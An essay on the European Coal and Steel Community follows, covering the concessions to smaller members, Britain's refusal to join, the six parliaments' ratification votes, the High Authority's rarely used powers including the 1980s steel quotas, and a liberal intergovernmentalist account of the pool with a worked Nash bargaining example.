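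Monnet had not planned for such a body, but he had worked with one before. Kaiser, in *Transnational Practices Governing European Integration*, describes Monnet's time on the Allied council that shared out merchant shipping in the First World War. Monnet accepted ministers' supervision there as unavoidable and hoped that they would approve what the officials proposed. That experience may have made the Dutch demand easier for him to accept. The demand is also relevant to the seventh condition, because one of the smallest producers had made a government check on the joint body one of its terms for joining.

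Belgium's problem was that many of its coal mines were old, deep and expensive to work, so German and Dutch coal would have undercut them in an open market. Along with the treaty, the six therefore signed a convention on transitional arrangements that provided for a five-year adjustment. During those years, mines with below-average costs, mainly in West Germany and the Netherlands, paid a levy that helped Belgian mines lower their prices, and the Belgian government also contributed money. The whole Socialist group still abstained when the Belgian Senate voted, because it feared for the mines.

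Italy had almost no coking coal and little iron ore, and its steel was expensive. It was trying to build a modern industry and did not want French and German mills to put it out of business first. The same convention let it keep tariffs on steel from the other five members during the transition, lowering them in stages. Its negotiators also wanted ore from French North Africa, which lay outside the common market, and obtained access through a separate understanding with France in early 1951.

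Luxembourg had the most concentrated interest of all. Steel dominated its economy, and its mills exported nearly all their output, so a decision by the High Authority could affect the whole country. The convention required the High Authority to take account of the very special importance of steel to Luxembourg. Even so, not all of Luxembourg's steel experts wanted a supranational body. Tony Rollman, who represented the country on international steel committees, proposed in the summer of 1950 a Steel Board in which governments, employers and labour would run the industry together. He had worked for the pre-war steel cartel, and according to Kaiser that experience shaped his preference. He later became a director in the High Authority's administration.

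None of these concessions was large compared with the Franco-German bargain. Most gave the four states extra time, and the larger members could easily grant them. The four also had reason to fear being left outside a market that included both France and West Germany, since those two could have gone ahead without them.

### Why Britain refused

British officials learned about the plan late and knew little about it. On 11 May 1950, Brook (1950) circulated a Cabinet Office paper, *French proposals to establish Franco-German coal and steel authority*, which began by explaining that everything the government knew came from a note the French ambassador had delivered two days earlier.

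France soon required every participating government to declare at the start that it aimed to pool coal and steel production under a new authority whose decisions would be binding. Negotiations would then work out the details. Britain offered to take part constructively, in the hope of finding a scheme it could join, but without making that commitment. France rejected the offer because it wanted to protect the principle it had already agreed with Adenauer.

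The Cabinet met on Friday 2 June, facing a French deadline of eight o'clock that evening. The UK Cabinet's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet* (1950) record general agreement that no British government could commit itself without a chance to assess the effect on key industries, exports and employment. Ministers also considered joining the talks with a reservation, as others had done, but thought nothing would harm relations with France more than entering with private doubts and then leaving. Some resented the ultimatum. The Cabinet proposed a meeting of ministers instead, but the French turned this down because they expected it to cause delay without bringing the two positions together.

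Other objections from the Labour government came out in Parliament. It had nationalised the coal mines and was closing some pits and opening others according to its own plans. Stafford Cripps, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked in a speech quoted in Hansard (1950) whether the government should leave such choices to a body that could shut a whole coalfield without social or political responsibility for the result. Hansard that July records Clement Attlee, the prime minister, saying that Britain could not agree in advance to hand its most vital economic forces to an authority that did not answer to governments. Maurice Edelman, a Labour member who liked the plan's purpose, told the Commons on the second day of its June debate that the supposedly independent members of the High Authority would form an oligarchy.

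Britain also sent three quarters of its direct steel exports outside Europe, with half going to Commonwealth countries, according to CVCE. The Cabinet did not want to accept the principle before consulting the Commonwealth, especially since the principle seemed to involve some loss of sovereignty.

### Could Britain simply afford to say no?

An outside option is what a state expects to get without an agreement. Britain's looked good in 1950 because it had its own coal and steel and overseas markets. France, by contrast, was about to lose its hold on German steel, and West Germany was still under occupation. If states pool control mainly when they have poor alternatives, Britain's refusal is unsurprising.

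Cripps gave a slightly different reason. In the Commons debate of 26 June 1950 he pointed out that Britain produced about half of Western Europe's coal and a third of its steel, while the Netherlands produced one fortieth of the coal and one hundred-and-fiftieth of the steel. He could understand the Dutch taking a risk with a small part of their economy, but he said no British government could take it with nearly the whole of its own. His argument concerns exposure, meaning how much of its economy a state puts under the joint body. But a heavily exposed state can still have bad alternatives to joining. Luxembourg depended far more on steel than Britain did, and it joined. Exposure alone does not explain Britain's refusal, and its alternatives explain more of it.

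Anthony Eden, who spoke for the Conservative opposition, drew the opposite conclusion from Cripps's figures. He argued that a country with more to contribute would have more influence, so the smallest producers had the most to fear. He wanted Britain to join the talks on the Dutch terms, and said he would accept a binding authority if its conditions and safeguards were right. Cripps answered that the Dutch had accepted the principles and kept only the right to say they did not work, while Britain wanted to question the principles themselves.

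The Conservatives took office in October 1951, nine months before the treaty came into force, and like Labour they did not ask to join the Community. Britain settled for a looser association. Two parties with different views on public ownership adopted the same policy, which suggests that Britain's circumstances mattered more than the party in power. This weakens Eden's account, which implies that the refusal came from Labour's attachment to its nationalised industries and had little to do with Britain's position.

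Another of Eden's points supports the outside-option explanation, although he did not intend it to. He reminded the Commons that the same Labour government had accepted a plan for an international atomic authority, more powerful than Schuman's, that would own nuclear materials, license research and carry out inspections. Britain had no atomic bomb at the time, and without an agreement it faced a world in which other countries had one. So ministers who refused to pool coal and steel had been willing to pool an industry in which Britain was weak. The comparison is imperfect because Soviet opposition meant that Britain never had to live with the consequences of accepting the plan.

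Britain is still not a clean test of whether good alternatives discourage pooling. The French terms forced a choice before anyone knew what the High Authority could do, and the six changed the Authority a good deal during the talks, partly by adding the Council that the Dutch wanted. Britain might have found the finished treaty easier to accept than the declaration. On balance the British case supports the view that they do, but it does not show that good alternatives rule pooling out, since nobody offered Britain a weaker commitment.

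### The votes

All six parliaments approved the treaty between October 1951 and June 1952. The figures, except the Bundestag's, come from CVCE's *Ratification of the ECSC Treaty*.

| State | Lower house | Upper house | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 62 to 6 (31 October 1951) | 36 to 2 (19 February 1952) | Communists |
| France | 377 to 233 (13 December 1951) | 182 to 32 (1 April 1952) | Communists, Gaullists |
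| West Germany | 232 to 143, 3 abstentions (11 January 1952) | Approved (1 February 1952) | Social Democrats, Communists |
| Belgium | 191 to 13, 13 abstentions (12 June 1952) | 102 to 4, 58 abstentions (5 February 1952) | Socialists abstained in the Senate |
| Luxembourg | 47 to 4 (13 May 1952) | No upper house | Communists |
| Italy | 265 to 98 (16 June 1952) | Approved without a count (15 March 1952) | Communists |

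The Bundestag cast 232 votes in favour, according to TIME and picture alliance (2026), a photo agency with pictures of the ballots. CVCE gives the result as 378 to 143, but 378 is the total number of votes cast.

Adenauer won in Bonn by a wider margin than people expected. According to TIME, the Ruhr industrialists on the right of his coalition came round after he obtained an Allied promise to end controls on coal exports and steel capacity sooner. With Schumacher ill, his deputy, Erich Ollenhauer, led the opposition in a much milder tone. The upper house, the Bundesrat, still did not fully trust the Allies to keep their word, and in July 1952 it called on the government to make sure they lifted all restraints on German iron and steel production.

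Ratification was harder in Paris, even though France had proposed the plan. The Communists saw the Community as hostile to the Soviet Union, and the Gaullists objected to a supranational High Authority. Most French steelmakers disliked the treaty because they expected it to hurt their prices and objected to planning and state control, but the manufacturers who bought their steel supported it. The government twice staked its survival on a confidence vote during the Assembly debates. Deputies also added demands for continued investment in French coal and steel, and for a canal along the Moselle to make shipping to and from Lorraine cheaper. In *France and Europe*, a report from Paris for the Spectator, Gillie (1951) called the result "an astonishing act of self-recovery" by an Assembly that had spent four months discrediting itself.

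In the upper house, the Council of the Republic, conservatives joined the Gaullists and Communists in opposing the treaty, putting it in danger. The government won the vote in the spring of 1952 only after making promises about the supply of coke to French steelworks. Monnet had not mentioned coal in his memorandum of May 1950, but assurances about it had become a condition of the senators' approval.

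## What powers did the states hand over, and were those powers used?

The six parliaments approved a treaty that let the High Authority, a body of nine officials, fine steelworks, undo mergers and ration coal between countries. The High Authority rarely used these powers, and the Commission, which inherited them in 1967, also used them rarely. The main exception came in the 1980s, when the Commission limited how much most of the Community's steelmakers could produce.

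### Who chose the High Authority and who paid for it

The governments chose eight of the High Authority's nine members by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. Under Article 10 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, five governments could outvote the sixth on appointments after the first six-year term. The sixth could still veto two candidates for a single vacancy, or four in a round that filled several seats. If it vetoed more, another government could ask the Community's Court of Justice to overrule it. Members could not work for a coal or steel business, or own a share in one, while in office or for three years afterwards. The High Authority decided by majority, so five members could commit the whole body.

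The High Authority raised its own money by charging coal and steel producers a levy on their output. The rate could not exceed 1% of the product's average value unless two thirds of the Council of Ministers agreed. The levy paid for staff, research and help for workers who lost their jobs. The High Authority could also borrow, but only to lend to firms. Governments paid no subscription, so none could punish it by withholding money.

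### Orders, inspections and fines

A decision by the High Authority was binding in every detail. A recommendation was binding only in its aim, and the firm or government could choose how to meet it. An opinion had no legal force. Firms had to obey decisions without their own parliaments having to pass a law. If a firm refused to pay a fine, its own country's authorities had to collect it. The High Authority's inspectors had the same rights in each country as that country's tax officials.

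| Matter | What the High Authority could do | The Council's part | Maximum fine on a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand data and check it | None | 1% of annual turnover |
| Prices | Ban discriminatory pricing; set maximum prices, or minimum prices in a crisis | Gave advice | Twice the value of the irregular sales, doubled for a repeat offence |
| Cartels | Forbid agreements between firms or authorise harmless ones | None | Twice the turnover on the products involved, or 10% of annual turnover if the aim was to restrict output |
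| Mergers | Approve, refuse or reverse them | Gave advice on the general rules | 15% of the value of the assets |
| Serious shortage | Ration coal and steel if the Council could not agree how to | Could ration by unanimous vote | Twice the value of goods that a firm withheld or diverted |
| Manifest crisis | Set production quotas | Had to assent | The value of the excess output |

The High Authority had less control over investment. It could make firms submit their plans and publish its opinion of them, but it usually could not stop a firm from building a new mill. But if it found that a project depended on illegal subsidies, the firm could pay for the project only out of its own funds.

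If governments disagreed during a shortage, the High Authority could ration supplies itself. It had to base each country's share on its consumption and exports, regardless of where the coal or steel came from. In a slump, however, disagreement between governments could leave the High Authority unable to act. The French had entered the negotiations worried about getting enough German coal, and the treaty protected them better against shortages than against slumps.

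### What governments kept

Governments kept control of general economic policy, including their budgets, general taxes and exchange rates. A state could, for example, make its steel cheaper abroad by devaluing its currency. If a state's action seriously distorted competition, the High Authority could recommend a remedy, but the government could choose the measures that best suited its own economy.

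Governments also kept control of several matters closer to the industry:

- Wages. Existing ways of setting pay continued. The High Authority could intervene only in special cases, such as when a firm paid abnormally low wages to undercut its rivals.
- Trade with the rest of the world. Each government set its own tariffs and issued its own import and export licences. The Council could fix upper and lower limits for tariffs, but only unanimously.
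- Freight charges. Governments kept their own transport policies, provided that carriers did not charge more for coal or steel because of the country it came from or was going to.

The High Authority had much stronger legal powers over a steel company than over a state that subsidised it. The treaty banned subsidies to coal and steel "in any form whatsoever", but the High Authority could not fine a government that paid them. It could set a deadline for the government to comply, and the government could appeal to the Court. If the government still did not comply, the High Authority needed a two-thirds majority in the Council before it could withhold payments or let other members retaliate. If those measures failed too, it could only refer the matter back to the Council.

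### How a production quota could be imposed

If demand for steel had collapsed in the 1950s and mills were selling at a loss to keep their furnaces running, the High Authority would first have had to consider indirect remedies, such as asking governments to adjust their own purchases. If these were not enough, it could have concluded that the Community faced a "manifest crisis", the treaty's term for a slump serious enough to justify quotas. Before imposing quotas, it would have had to consult a committee of producers, workers, consumers and dealers, and obtain the Council's assent.

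Once the Council agreed, the High Authority would set a production limit for each firm. It could also charge firms for every tonne above a reference level and pay the proceeds to firms that fell below theirs. The International Steel Cartel had used much the same scheme in 1926, but its producers ran it for themselves.

The Council's assent normally required four of the six votes, including that of at least one state that produced 20% or more of the Community's coal and steel by value, which in practice meant France or West Germany. If the vote split three to three, the High Authority could resubmit its proposal, which passed if two states that each met the 20% threshold supported it.

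France and West Germany could therefore block any quota together, even if the other four states wanted it. Neither could block one alone, but either could with two smaller states, because a tied vote passed only if both France and West Germany supported the quota. If both wanted a quota, they needed only one other state to carry it.

Quotas were easier to end than to start. If any government proposed ending them, they lapsed unless a majority of the Council voted to keep them.

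### The Court, the Assembly and the fifty-year term

The governments jointly appointed the Court's seven judges for six-year terms. A government, the Council or an affected firm had one month to challenge a decision by the High Authority. The judges could annul it if the High Authority had exceeded its powers, broken the treaty or ignored an essential procedure, but they could not usually review its assessment of the economy.

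The Assembly had 78 members, whom the national parliaments normally chose from their own ranks. France, West Germany and Italy had 18 each, Belgium and the Netherlands 10 each, and Luxembourg 4. The Assembly could not make laws, but it debated the High Authority's annual report and could force all nine of the Authority's members to resign by a two-thirds vote.

The treaty ran for fifty years, and none of its hundred articles let a member leave early. But a government could seek relief if it thought the High Authority was causing "fundamental and persistent disturbances" in its economy. The High Authority then had to consult the Council and decide whether to change course, and the government could appeal to the Court. These provisions, together with the narrow scope and the Council, which the Dutch had insisted on, gave the six most of what the seventh condition describes.

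### A common market with few tariffs to remove

The High Authority had few formal barriers to abolish when it opened the common market in 1953. Alter and Steinberg (2007) conclude in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* that the opening was mainly symbolic, because no tariffs or import quotas protected these markets by then. Italy's steel duties, which the transitional convention let it keep, were an exception.

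The more important barriers were harder to remove. The French government kept controlling domestic steel prices, which the treaty did not allow, and compensated its steelmakers with cheap credit. The Italian government built up a steel industry with public money and protection, and output rose from 3 million tonnes in 1951 to over 9 million in 1961. West Germany helped its firms through tax breaks and easy credit. The break-up of the Ruhr companies, which had nearly wrecked the treaty negotiations, had slowed by 1952 and ended by 1958.

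The High Authority also failed to make firms charge the prices they advertised, and many firms ignored their own price lists. Firms had to publish these lists so that buyers could see whether they were paying more than others because of their nationality. Under the ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 30-53 of 2 May 1953* (1953), the rules also covered firms' selling agents, and firms were responsible if their agents broke them.

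The High Authority imposed no penalties and waited eight months before acting, according to an opinion on lagen.nu by an Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules. In January 1954 the High Authority relaxed the rules instead, letting prices differ from the published ones by up to 2.5%, a tolerance that became known as the "Monnet margin". France and Italy both challenged it in court, and on 21 December 1954 the judges annulled the article that had created it, in a judgment that CVCE reproduces. According to the headnote to *France v ECSC High Authority* (1954), firms had to publish their prices before they sold anything, without exception.

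Alter and Steinberg attribute these cases to French and Italian steelmakers, but the two countries' governments brought them. They also cite two contemporary views of the margin. The economist William Diebold thought it showed that the High Authority could not enforce its rules, while Ernst Haas, the political scientist who founded neofunctionalism, saw it as a sign of flexibility. The High Authority's conduct supports Diebold's view, because it did not have to ask the Council before fining firms that broke the price rules, yet it chose not to fine them.

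Some of the High Authority's staff did not believe in the new system either. According to Kaiser, Max Kohnstamm, its secretary, warned Monnet in August 1953 that Tony Rollman, its director for steel, did not think a revolution in the European economy was possible. Officials close to the industry kept up the old habits of consultation and cartels.

The Court had more success with the German miners' bonus, a state subsidy that Dutch coal producers challenged in 1956. The judges ruled it illegal in 1961, but West Germany did not repeal it until 1964, after years of pressure from the High Authority.

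### The governments refuse the coal plan

By 1958 Europe had too much coal. Lower Atlantic freight rates had made American coal cheap, and customers were switching to oil and gas. Stocks at the mines rose from 7 million tonnes in 1957 to 22 million in 1958. Even coal from the Ruhr, the most competitive in Europe, went unsold, according to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (2016). The High Authority asked the Council to recognise a manifest crisis so that it could limit production and imports.

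The Council voted on the High Authority's plan on 14 May 1959, with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in favour and France, West Germany and Italy against. In *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, Laybourn (1959) noted in Le Monde that the plan would have passed if only one of the two big coal producers had opposed it. Four votes in favour would therefore have been enough if France had changed sides, but not if Italy had, because the two big producers, France and West Germany, would both still have been opposed.

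The French minister, Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, told reporters that most of the Council thought the crisis was limited and would soon ease. He also said that a supranational authority should not restrict the output of individual firms, although Article 58 of the treaty provided for such limits. According to Time's *Western Europe Old Habits*, Ludwig Erhard, the West German economics minister, preferred a duty of $4.76 a ton on American coal. The French feared that quotas would help Belgium by moving its unemployment to France. Italy and Luxembourg both wanted to keep buying cheap American coal, which may explain why Luxembourg's minister committed himself to a vote in favour only after repeated requests.

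Belgium had the worst-hit mines and threatened to cut its coal market off from the rest of the Community. That evening the ministers agreed to raise aid for its partly unemployed miners from $2 million to $5 million. They also accepted further subsidies to lower the price of Belgian coal and a High Authority contribution to the cost of closing pits. The six would pool money to help Belgium but would not let a joint body limit production at their own mines.

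After the refusal, the High Authority could still act over a government's objections where it did not need the Council's assent. In the autumn of 1963 it proposed a common trade policy, but the governments could not agree on how far to protect their steelmakers from cheap imports. The High Authority then issued binding recommendations that set a minimum tariff of 9%. The French government complained about the supranational method.

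### Why the rules went unenforced

The treaty's drafters had prepared for a shortage that did not occur. Steel sold well in the 1950s but was never critically scarce. France's main economic reason for the pool had been access to German coking coal, which mattered less once American coking coal became plentiful and cheap. Mutual dependence, the third condition, was therefore weaker within a few years of the treaty than in 1950. The Community survived, though it also required little of its members.

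Governments had little reason to let the High Authority expose their firms to foreign competition, because they wanted to protect jobs and expand their own industries. Steelmakers sold mostly at home and were content not to compete in each other's markets. French manufacturers who bought steel did want open markets, but their government went on controlling prices. The High Authority also had little power over many of the policies that distorted trade, such as cheap state loans, national regulations and exchange rates.

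These reasons explain the weak enforcement better than a lack of legal power does. The High Authority could fine firms for breaking price rules, and inspectors could have compared invoices with published lists. But it would have been punishing firms whose governments were helping them, and it needed those governments' assent in a crisis.

This qualifies the fifth condition, that the industry be countable. Counting the tonnes of steel leaving a mill is much easier than detecting a secret discount. Even when officials could detect a breach, they had to be willing to act on it.

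### The steel quotas of the 1980s

Governments eventually asked for the treaty's strongest power. World demand for steel fell from 1974, just as new producers in developing countries were starting to export. Prices inside the Community dropped by 40% in the first year. France asked for a declaration of manifest crisis in 1975, but its partners refused.

The Commission tried voluntary measures first. From January 1977, under a plan named after commissioner Henri Simonet, firms individually promised to keep their deliveries to levels the Commission suggested. His successor, Étienne Davignon, added minimum prices and agreements with other countries to limit their exports to the Community. Some firms refused to cooperate, especially small, efficient ones around Brescia in northern Italy. Others disguised price cuts as rebates or delivered more than they had promised. The Commission fined about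 twenty firms in 1978 and 1979.

When demand fell sharply again in 1980, the voluntary system broke down, and the Commission asked the Council for compulsory quotas. According to Norman Tebbit, a British industry minister, every member except West Germany agreed at first, and the ministers reached unanimity on 30 October after three meetings and some compromises (Hansard, 1981). The treaty did not require unanimity for quotas, so the others could have tried to outvote West Germany, but they bargained with it instead. According to Alter and Steinberg, West Germany gave way in return for a policy of phasing out state aid to steelmakers.

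The Commission declared a manifest crisis on 31 October 1980, in Decision No 2794/80. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (1990) gives that date in its chronology. Alter and Steinberg give 1981, perhaps because the first quotas expired on 30 June that year. The Council had assented to a new set earlier that month, according to Hansard.

The Commission set a quota for every company that made more than 6,000 tonnes a quarter. According to *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (1981), for each month of the quarter it took the firm's highest output in that calendar month between July 1977 and June 1980, then cut it by a percentage.

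If a mill's best October, November and December had produced 100,000, 90,000 and 110,000 tonnes, its reference output for the last quarter of 1980 would be 300,000 tonnes. A 15% cut would limit it to 255,000 tonnes. If it made 265,000, the Commission could fine it up to the value of the extra 10,000. The actual cuts varied by product, and the Commission also limited the share of its output that a firm could sell inside the Community. Overall, the Commission aimed to bring crude steel output 14.2% below its level a year earlier, according to Hansard.

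Firms could ask for a higher quota and could go to court. The steelmaker in Reischl's case had just opened a new furnace and said its capacity had grown by more than 15%, enough to qualify for an increase. The Commission calculated growth of only 9.35% for 1980 and refused the increase. It later put the growth at 16.98% for 1981 and recalculated the firm's quota. The company also complained that its notice had come from a computer centre and might never have been signed, but Reischl advised the Court to reject this objection.

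The quotas covered about 80% of steel products but left out stainless sheet, so its makers, who belonged to an association called the Sendzimir Club, tried to set up their own. In January 1983 the Community's stainless producers signed an agreement to limit output. Four days later, Davignon and the competition commissioner reminded the steel industry's association that the official quotas did not justify private cartels. The agreement collapsed within six months. The club made another in 1986, with fines for members who sold too much, and in 1990 the Commission found that the club had broken the treaty.

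It is hard to tell how much the official quotas mattered. Governments continued to rescue their own firms, and France nationalised much of its steel industry while the Community was tightening its subsidy rules. Alter and Steinberg cite the economist Kent Jones, who concluded that cheating on prices stopped only when rising input costs made the official prices profitable. The Community did use this period to close outdated plants. Alter and Steinberg place the end of most intervention in 1986, though a later court opinion on lagen.nu cites a 1988 decision that extended the quotas for some products.

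Governments agreed in 1980 to what they had refused in 1959 because by then they had spent heavily on national rescues that had not worked, and they accepted that demand would not recover. They could also blame the Commission for closures. Alter and Steinberg add that the treaty would expire in 2002, so governments could lend the Commission great power without fearing that it would keep it. This is the least convincing of their explanations, because ministers facing a collapse in prices had little reason to worry about what would happen in twenty-two years.

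When steel went into another recession in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked the Commission to intervene again, but the member states refused. In March 1991 the Commission announced that it would let the treaty expire on schedule and bring coal and steel under the ordinary rules of the common market. By 1994 it had stopped lending to firms for investment, and the remaining funds went mainly to research.

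### Slight economic effects and political reassurance

The historian John Gillingham, whom Alter and Steinberg quote, judged in 1991 that the Community's economic impact in its early years was "slight". He thought it had changed neither business practices nor the level at which governments made economic policy. Diebold had likewise found little evidence in 1959 that it had altered the pattern of production or trade. Haas pointed out that the six were trading more coal and steel with each other, but the increase alone does not show that the Community caused it. Alter and Steinberg extend Gillingham's verdict to the Community's whole fifty years. They doubt that the European steel industry would have looked very different without the Community, even after the quotas.

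Gillingham nevertheless credits the Schuman Plan with ending the rival attempts to dominate heavy industry that had wrecked earlier efforts to reorganise Europe, and with tying West Germany to France and the West. Alter and Steinberg agree that the Community reassured West Germany's neighbours, but add that other factors also shaped its policies.

The High Authority changed little about the industry, but it could still have reassured France, because France got much of what it wanted when the treaty was signed. West Germany had accepted common rules, and both countries had given up the idea of controlling the Ruhr alone. The treaty also gave France some protection in a serious shortage, when the High Authority could have rationed Ruhr coal even if West Germany objected, because it needed the Council's assent for quotas but not for rationing.

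The evidence that the Community reassured France is even weaker than the evidence on prices and trade. Alter and Steinberg argue that German industry could not have dominated the European market in the 1950s, so France's fears might have faded without the Community. The Community's protection against a coal shortage was also never tested. The crisis of 1959 was a glut, so it did not show whether German mines would have obeyed an order to send scarce coal to Lorraine.

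## How does liberal intergovernmentalism explain the pool?

Liberal intergovernmentalism, a theory that the American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik developed in the 1990s, can explain an authority that rarely used its powers. It holds that governments join such bodies for specific, mostly economic benefits and hand over powers so that their partners will trust them to keep the bargain. Handing over a power can build that trust even if nobody ever has to use it.

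Verdun traces the theory to Moravcsik's teacher Stanley Hoffmann, who argued in the 1960s that national governments decided how far European integration went. Hoffmann thought that states might integrate their economies but were much less likely to integrate in security and defence. Coal and steel mattered to both the economy and defence in 1950, which made the pool an awkward case for this view. Moravcsik kept Hoffmann's focus on governments and added that their goals come from groups inside each country. The word "liberal" refers to this addition, not to liberal parties.

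### Preferences, bargains and institutions

Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig, in *Liberal Intergovernmentalism*, explain major steps in integration in three stages, each with its own theory.

In the first stage, a government forms its national preferences, the goals it brings to a negotiation. Domestic groups press the government for what they want, and it combines their demands into a national position. Producers usually press hardest, because a policy that costs each steelmaker millions may save each buyer of a saucepan only a few pennies. Jupille and Parsons (2022) note in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?* that the theory expects whole industries to lobby together. Steelworkers and steel company owners should usually want the same trade policy, because neither can move quickly into another industry.

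Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig reject the common reading that business always gets its way. They claim that preferences are "issue-specific", meaning that what a government wants for steel depends on concerns about steel and does not simply follow from its general foreign policy. Wanting cheaper coke for French furnaces would be an issue-specific reason for the pool, but wanting to please Washington would not.

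Next, the governments bargain over terms. The result depends mainly on what each would get without a deal. A government that can do well alone gets better terms because it can threaten to walk away, while the governments with the most to gain tend to concede the most. The theory assumes that governments know a lot about each other's positions and that negotiating takes little time or effort, so they can usually reach a deal without a broker.

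Finally, the governments design institutions to hold each other to the deal, because countries often have a reason to promise co-operation and then break their word. If every country opens its steel market, all of them gain, but each would gain more by selling freely abroad while protecting its own mills. This prisoner's dilemma can leave every market closed even though all the countries would prefer open ones. The solution is a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because the government making it has made breaking it difficult or harmful to itself.

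Governments can commit themselves by delegating decisions to an independent body, as they did with the High Authority, or by agreeing to accept majority votes, as they did on some matters in the Council. Moravcsik uses "pooling" only for majority voting, while pooled control also covers orders from the High Authority.

### A theory tested on later cases

In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Moravcsik studied five decisions by France, Germany and Britain, from the talks that led to the European Economic Community to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. His main cases begin in 1955, four years after the six signed the coal and steel treaty, so the Coal and Steel Community is not among them. The choice of cases matters because, as Hooghe and Marks (2019) remark in *Is liberal intergovernmentalism regressive?*, scholars have rarely associated a theory so closely with a single book. Anyone who uses the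 theory to explain the pool is mostly extending it to a period that Moravcsik did not test.

Moravcsik has also written a little about the pool in *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration?* (2013), a review of a book by Sebastian Rosato. Rosato explained the early Community as an attempt by France and Germany to balance against the Soviet Union and each other. Moravcsik agreed that France had to solve the Ruhr problem in a way that dealt with the Soviet threat and its own fear of German power, but he objected to treating these as the only causes. He also criticised Rosato for leaving out the historian Alan Milward's *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984), which he called the most important scholarly work on the Coal and Steel Community.

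Moravcsik also pointed out that geopolitics and related ideology had an important effect in seven of his fifteen cases, where a case is one country's position on one decision. In three of the seven, they fundamentally changed the outcome. Evidence that security mattered in 1950 therefore does not refute the theory, but it leaves open whether economic interests came first.

### Milward and the Monnet Plan

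Milward thought Monnet wanted the pool more to rescue his investment programme, the Monnet Plan, than to unite Europe or contain Germany. In a line that Moravcsik quotes, Milward wrote that "the Schuman Plan was invented to safeguard the Monnet Plan". The Monnet Plan depended on Ruhr coke, and France's claim to that coke was about to lapse with the Ruhr Authority.

The drafts of the declaration support Milward, because they made the sale of coal and steel on identical terms an essential objective. Monnet's memorandum of 3 May 1950 supports him less clearly, because Monnet did not mention coal in it and gave at least as much space to the Cold War as to steel.

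Milward later made this part of a broader thesis, which van der Harst summarises in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 2008 journal issue on history and theory. Governments clung to their sovereignty and accepted supranational solutions only where their national interests, mostly economic ones, overlapped. Handing over control could still strengthen a state, because its citizens had more reason to support it if joint rules helped it provide growth and welfare that it could not have provided alone. Milward called this the "rescue" of the nation-state. Sharing control of steel may have been the French government's best way to carry out its own plan for the industry.

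Other historians found this incomplete. Wilfried Loth, writing in the same issue, listed economic productivity as only one of four forces behind integration, along with peace between states, the German question, and Europeans' wish to hold their own against the new world powers.

Verdun notes that Moravcsik's core message resembles Milward's, but the two differ about which domestic actors matter. Milward's main actor in 1950 is an official with a national programme to protect, whereas Moravcsik starts with private groups that lobby the government. If Monnet proposed the pool to save his investment plan, that is evidence of an economic motive, but it supports Milward's theory more than Moravcsik's.

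### French steelmakers opposed the pool

If producers shape national preferences, French steelmakers should have supported the Schuman Plan, or at least not united against it. Parsons (2002), in *Showing Ideas as Causes*, found that French coal and steel firms and the main employers' association flatly opposed it. They feared open competition with the Germans, did not want to answer to a supranational authority, and wanted to keep the Ruhr Authority. The Ministry of Industry officials in charge of coal and steel largely agreed. Schuman and Monnet had kept the industry out of the planning, and they continued to limit the influence of others in Paris once the negotiations began.

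This counts heavily against the theory because steel is the kind of industry where the theory should work well. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig expect it to do best where domestic interests are intense, certain and well organised, and they give farming as an easy case. In the 1960s French farmers wanted access to German markets at high prices, and the French government got it for them. French steelmakers in 1950 were also organised and knew what they wanted, but their government proposed the opposite.

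A defender of the theory could answer that steelmakers were not the only economic group in France, and that manufacturers who bought steel supported the treaty. But Parsons found that every interest group criticised the plan when Schuman announced it. If the manufacturers began to support it during the ratification debate, their support cannot explain why Schuman proposed it.

Industry more plausibly influenced what the government had to concede to get the treaty ratified. French deputies and senators obtained promises that helped French steel, such as supplies of coke. The theory allows for such concessions to an industry that expects to lose. But Parsons also found that Schuman won votes from centrists and conservative Independents with concessions on colonial policy, which had nothing to do with steel.

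The best reply is that security changed the outcome in 1950, as it did in three of Moravcsik's later cases. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig partly justify their emphasis on economics by noting that war between Western Europe's democracies had become a remote prospect. French ministers could not take that for granted in 1950, ten years after Germany invaded their country. This reply saves the theory but narrows its scope, since the theory could be right about the European Economic Community while leaving out much of what produced the pool.

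Adenauer's dealings with German business suggest the same limit. In 1955 he wanted another pool for a single sector, such as atomic power or transport, with strong central institutions. Moravcsik recounts that business leaders threatened to withdraw their support, and that within hours Adenauer had broken with Monnet and backed the customs union they preferred. When the Ruhr steelmakers opposed him in 1951, they won concessions but did not stop him. The Allies could still break up their companies then, which gave Adenauer an argument he no longer had in 1955, when the occupation was ending.

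### Why France gained by moving early

The theory explains the bargaining between France and Germany better than it explains France's goals. The following example uses invented numbers to show how outside options shape a deal.

Suppose a coal and steel pool would be worth 100 to France and Germany together. In 1950 France expects to get 40 without a pool, because Allied controls still hold back German steel, and Germany expects to get 20. The pool adds 40 to their combined 60. If they split that gain evenly, each gets 20 more than it would without a pool, so France gets 60 and Germany gets 40.

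Suppose they wait until the controls end. France then expects 20 without a pool, and Germany expects 50. The gain from pooling is 30, so each gets 15 more than its outside option. France ends up with 35 and Germany with 65.

| | France's outside option | Germany's outside option | Gain from the pool | France gets | Germany gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal in 1950 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
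| Deal after controls end | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 65 |

The pool is worth 100 in both cases, but France's share falls by 25 if it waits. If the two sides split the gains from agreement evenly, each side's share is 50 plus half of its own outside option minus half of the other side's. Waiting improves Germany's outside option by 30, which lowers France's share by 15, and worsens France's own option by 20, which lowers its share by another 10.

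The even split comes from the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, in which the two sides choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. In 1950 a division of 60 and 40 gives gains of 20 and 20, with a product of 400. A division of 70 and 30 gives gains of 30 and 10, with a product of 300. Jupille and Parsons confirm that liberal intergovernmentalism borrows its account of bargaining from models of this kind. Real governments may not split their gains evenly, but France does worse by waiting, whatever share of the gain it can win, because its outside option and the total gain both shrink.

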